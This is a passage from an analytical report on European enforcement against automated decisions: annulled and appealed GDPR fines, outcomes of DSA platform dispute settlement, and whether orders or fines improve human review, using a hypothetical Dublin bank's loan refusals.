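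### How much of the money companies have paid

By May 2026, European authorities had announced about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines. According to PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026), the cyber risk advisory firm Alliance Risk calculated that courts had annulled or companies were still contesting about €2.8 billion of this, nearly 40%.

That figure combines annulled fines with fines still under appeal. Courts had annulled two fines totalling €761 million, about 11% of the total. The other 29% was four fines under appeal, three on Meta and one on TikTok, and the companies may yet lose. A pending appeal shows only that a company objects to its fine, so it does not establish Alliance Risk's claim that large companies "have learned to exploit" weaknesses in the framework.

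The figure for the share under appeal is also too low. In April 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission's list, *Fines*, showed 12 fines under appeal, worth about €4.02 billion. Together with the two annulled fines, these make up about two-thirds of the €7.1 billion. That share excludes appeals in other countries, such as Uber's against its Dutch fines of 2023 and 2024. Such totals are rough because some authorities keep fines confidential, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026).

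Ireland has collected 21 of the 35 fines on its list, but only about €20 million of €4.04 billion, or 0.5%. A single fine on Meta accounts for €17 million of the amount collected. Companies and public bodies have mostly paid the small fines, while large technology companies have contested nearly all of the big ones. Many of their appeals concern the EDPB's interventions in Irish cases. In February 2026 the EU's Court of Justice allowed WhatsApp to challenge the EDPB decision behind its 2021 fine of €225 million, which could help some of the other appeals progress, according to Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026).

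The Dublin bank is more like the organisations that paid their fines, including Bank of Ireland, which paid €463,000 and €750,000 in two cases, and the Irish Credit Bureau, which paid €90,000. The Dublin bank would probably pay a fine of that size within a year or two, but a €50 million fine would give it a good reason to appeal.

### Why courts annulled the Amazon and OpenAI fines

Neither of the courts that annulled fines in March 2026 found that the company had acted lawfully.

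Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over personalised advertising. The country's Administrative Court agreed that Amazon had no valid legal basis for using people's data in this way and had not informed them properly. But it annulled the fine because the CNPD had not assessed whether Amazon was at least negligent. The EU's Court of Justice made negligence or intent a condition for fines only after the CNPD's decision, as the CNPD (2026) explains. In August 2026 the CNPD's president said it was preparing a new decision but it was too early to say when it would be ready, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026).

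Authorities should be able to avoid this fault fairly easily in future, and the EDPB already tells them to check for negligence in its draft guidelines on fines. A bank that ignored its own records of 84-second reviews would find it hard to argue that it had been careful.

The OpenAI ruling may be harder to work around. Italy's authority, the Garante, fined the company €15 million in November 2024 for breaches connected with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the launch, so each country's authority could act. In February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland, and annulled the fine on that ground without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

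*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis of the judgment, doubts that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any Irish establishment, and suggests that the Court of Justice may have to settle the point. If Ireland can't punish such conduct, no one can, and a foreign supplier of recruitment software could end an investigation into its past conduct by opening an office in another EU country. The Dublin bank could not escape that way, because it has been in Ireland all along.

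France's highest administrative court has been less drastic. PPC Land reports that it cut a €32 million fine on an Amazon logistics company to €15 million in December 2025 and upheld a €40 million fine on the advertising company Criteo in March 2026.

### Cases that outlast the software

In May 2018, 10,000 people complained about Amazon through a French privacy group, according to Decision Marketing's *Court shoots down €746m ‘flawed’ Amazon GDPR fine*. Nearly eight years later, the case went back to the regulator. The annulment in the OpenAI case came more than three years after ChatGPT launched, and by then OpenAI had replaced the model behind the product several times. The Uber fine concerns conduct that ended in 2022, and the appeal is still pending.

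If the Dublin bank replaced its scoring software every two years, a case as long as Amazon's would end while the bank was using its fourth version. The authority could still fine the bank for what it did with the first version, but ordering it to correct that version would be pointless.

However, failures of human oversight may outlast the software. If an officer has 84 seconds to review each refusal, replacing the scoring model does not give the officer more time. An order about staffing could still be useful after several software updates, so regulators have a reason to write orders about the review process instead of a particular model.

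### What each remedy does for the person refused

Suppose the bank wrongly refuses the applicant a €10,000 loan at 7% interest, and she borrows the money elsewhere at 12%. Over five years she pays about €1,470 more. The possible remedies would affect her and later applicants differently:

| Remedy | What she gets | What later applicants get |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the bank | Nothing, because the money goes to the state | Better decisions, if the fine changes the bank's conduct |
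| Order to stop or change a practice | Nothing, unless the order also covers past refusals | Protection from the same breach, if the bank obeys |
| Fresh human decision | A chance of the loan, which she may no longer need | Little, unless the bank looks for the same mistake in other files |
| Compensation | Up to €1,470, and perhaps something for distress | Little, unless many people claim |
| Suspension of the software | Nothing for the past refusal | No more wrong refusals by the software, but slower loans for everyone |

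Only a fresh decision or compensation can remedy the harm to her, and which is better depends on how long she has to wait. A proper review within a week could get her the cheaper loan before she signs for the expensive one. After two years, compensation would probably suit her better, though she would have to prove that a careful officer would have approved her application.

An authority could combine these remedies by ordering the bank to have people reconsider every refusal from the period of the breach and to change how it makes new decisions. People who had been wrongly refused could then claim their losses without having to discover the mistake themselves. The Robodebt settlements had some of this effect, but they came years after the harm.

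### What people get when someone reviews their case

A new decision is worth little if the reviewer nearly always confirms the first one. The largest set of figures on how often this happens comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, but they cover posts and accounts on online platforms, not loans or jobs.

Users can complain to the platform, which must not leave the answer to software alone. They can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator (Coimisiún na Meán, *Out of Court Dispute Settlement Bodies*, 2024). The procedure is free or nearly free for users, and the platform pays for it. The body's decision does not bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith.

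Platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through internal complaints, according to European Commission figures reported by Pingen (2026) in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. That is nearly 50 million corrections, far more than any court could have made. The total doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the complaints, or how many of the other 70% were also mistakes.

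The independent bodies reverse a larger share of the decisions they examine. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six social media platforms between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre ruled for the user in 88% of its 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of them, it did so by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed material. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases it could review.

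Even the 59% needs breaking down, because most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post. Decisions against the users themselves are closer to a refused loan or a closed driver account:

| Cases reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' internal complaints | 165 million | About 30% |
| Appeals Centre: posts the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
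| Appeals Centre: accounts the platform suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Appeals Centre: reported posts the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Campaign groups submitted many of the disputes about posts left up, and probably chose clear examples. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 disputes from three such groups and ruled against the platform in 68% of them.

Another body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of the cases that involved a substantive legal review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. User Rights staff helped to write the article. The bodies also have some reason to be generous to users, who choose where to take their disputes and might avoid a body known for siding with platforms. However, in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, platforms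 reversed their own decisions early, after seeing the user's explanation. This supports the view that review works better when the affected person can add something.

None of these percentages is an error rate, because people choose which decisions to contest. The *Lokken* complaint, for example, gives a 0.2% appeal rate and a 90% reversal rate. Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, between 0.18% and 99.98% of all denials could have been wrong, because nobody reviewed the other 99.8%. A high reversal rate is still good evidence that someone with a grievance should appeal, and it gives regulators a reason to sample uncontested decisions.

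### Whether the platforms obey

Winning a dispute often does not change what the platform does. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' disputes and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. It does not receive consistent information about the rest of its cases.

User Rights systematically asks platforms what they did in response to its recommendations. According to Eder and colleagues, the final outcome matched its recommendation in about 90% of cases at TikTok but about 13% at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta's platforms. The law and the reviewers were the same for both companies, and the results apparently differed because TikTok cooperated and Meta mostly did not.

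People with suspended accounts fared worst. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but the platforms supplied the relevant material in fewer than 150. They sometimes sent the text of a user's profile instead of the post that had supposedly broken the rules. Someone who earns a living through an account could win by default without anyone examining the suspension, and still not get the account back.

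*Rights Without Reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the largest platforms' reporting, complaint and dispute procedures and also found serious deficiencies. A right to independent review of bank or employer decisions would require a reviewer that can at least compel the organisation to hand over the file and make a binding decision. Courts and data protection authorities have both powers, which dispute bodies such as the Appeals Centre lack, but they take much longer than the Appeals Centre's average of 65 days.

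### Orders that changed conduct

The evidence that orders change conduct is better than the evidence that fines do. In March 2023 the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The fine came 19 months later and was later overturned. The ban's effect was incomplete, since the Garante later accused OpenAI of failing to run a public information campaign it had also ordered.

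The Irish authority changed how two companies trained AI without fining either. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and it resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

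Amazon also complied with the Luxembourg authority's order before the court hearing. The law firm CMS reports that by January 2026 Amazon was relying on users' consent for the disputed advertising. The order came with a large fine, so it is impossible to say how much each influenced Amazon's decision. Amazon may also have complied because it expected to lose on the legal question.

Orders have limits too. TikTok has appealed against an order to stop transferring data to China, and an Irish court has conditionally suspended the order while the appeal continues. A company that depends on a practice will probably fight an order to stop it as hard as it would fight a fine.

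These examples are also only loosely related to human oversight. A company can add a privacy notice in a few weeks, and anyone can check that it is there. Hiring reviewers, training them and letting them overrule the software is slower, more expensive and harder to verify. Uber's case is more relevant, but the company stopped its automated deactivations years before the 2026 fine, so the fine cannot have caused the change. The drivers' complaint or the earlier lawsuits might have. Courts and litigation have also helped to end whole government systems, including SyRI and Robodebt, but neither case shows that a human review team became better at its job.

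### Whether fines deter anyone else

The cases above show only what a few companies did after a regulator confronted them. They don't show whether fining Amazon or Uber led any other company, such as a bank, to hire reviewers. The usual argument for large fines is that they have this wider effect, because other companies see them and obey the law, and that is plausible.

A bank might find it cheaper to risk a fine than to review its refusals. The lender with 200,000 refusals a year would spend about €1.3 million annually on ten-minute reviews of them all, or about €8 million over six years. If it skipped the reviews and had a one-in-ten chance of being fined over that period, the fine would have to exceed about €80 million for skipping them to cost more, on average, than doing them. The GDPR's 4% limit allows a fine that large only if the bank's annual turnover is at least €2 billion. Years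 of delay on appeal would weaken the threat further.

Managers may also fear bad publicity, compensation claims or the cost of an investigation, and many want to obey the law anyway. But the calculation above suggests that raising the chance of an inspection could deter more than raising the fine. If the chance of an inspection were one in two, a fine of €16 million would be enough. New York's experience with hiring audits suggests the same, since few employers published audits under a law that the city hardly enforced.

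Unlike a fine, an order removes what the bank saves by not paying reviewers, provided the authority checks that the bank is reviewing its refusals as ordered. The bank then has to keep paying for reviewers, whatever happens to the fine. Orders are therefore more useful against a company the authority has already caught, while deterring other companies depends mostly on fines.

### Data that could settle the question

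Some of the necessary figures may soon be available for platforms. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many disputes went to independent bodies, how those disputes ended and what share of the bodies' decisions the platforms carried out. The Commission has also ordered a study that covers platforms' data sharing and whether dispute outcomes can be enforced across borders, as Júlia Tar reports in *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* (2026). The GDPR and the AI Act don't require comparable figures from banks or employers.

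To find out whether enforcement changes how organisations review AI decisions, researchers would need to measure review before and after enforcement, and compare organisations that faced it with similar ones that did not. Staff numbers, time per file and the share of contested decisions reversed would help, but the clearest answer would come from seeded-error tests, which put deliberate errors into files and count how many the reviewers catch.

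Countries can choose whether to join the data protection authorities' 2027 action on recruitment, so researchers could compare those that take part with those that don't. Suppose recruiters in participating countries reinstate 20% of wrongly rejected test candidates before the action and 50% a year after it, while the figure elsewhere rises from 20% to 25%. The action would then have improved review by about 25 percentage points, if no other change had affected only one of the groups. Researchers could also test employers that no authority had inspected, to see whether the threat of enforcement was enough to improve review. They would have to run the first tests before the inspections begin.
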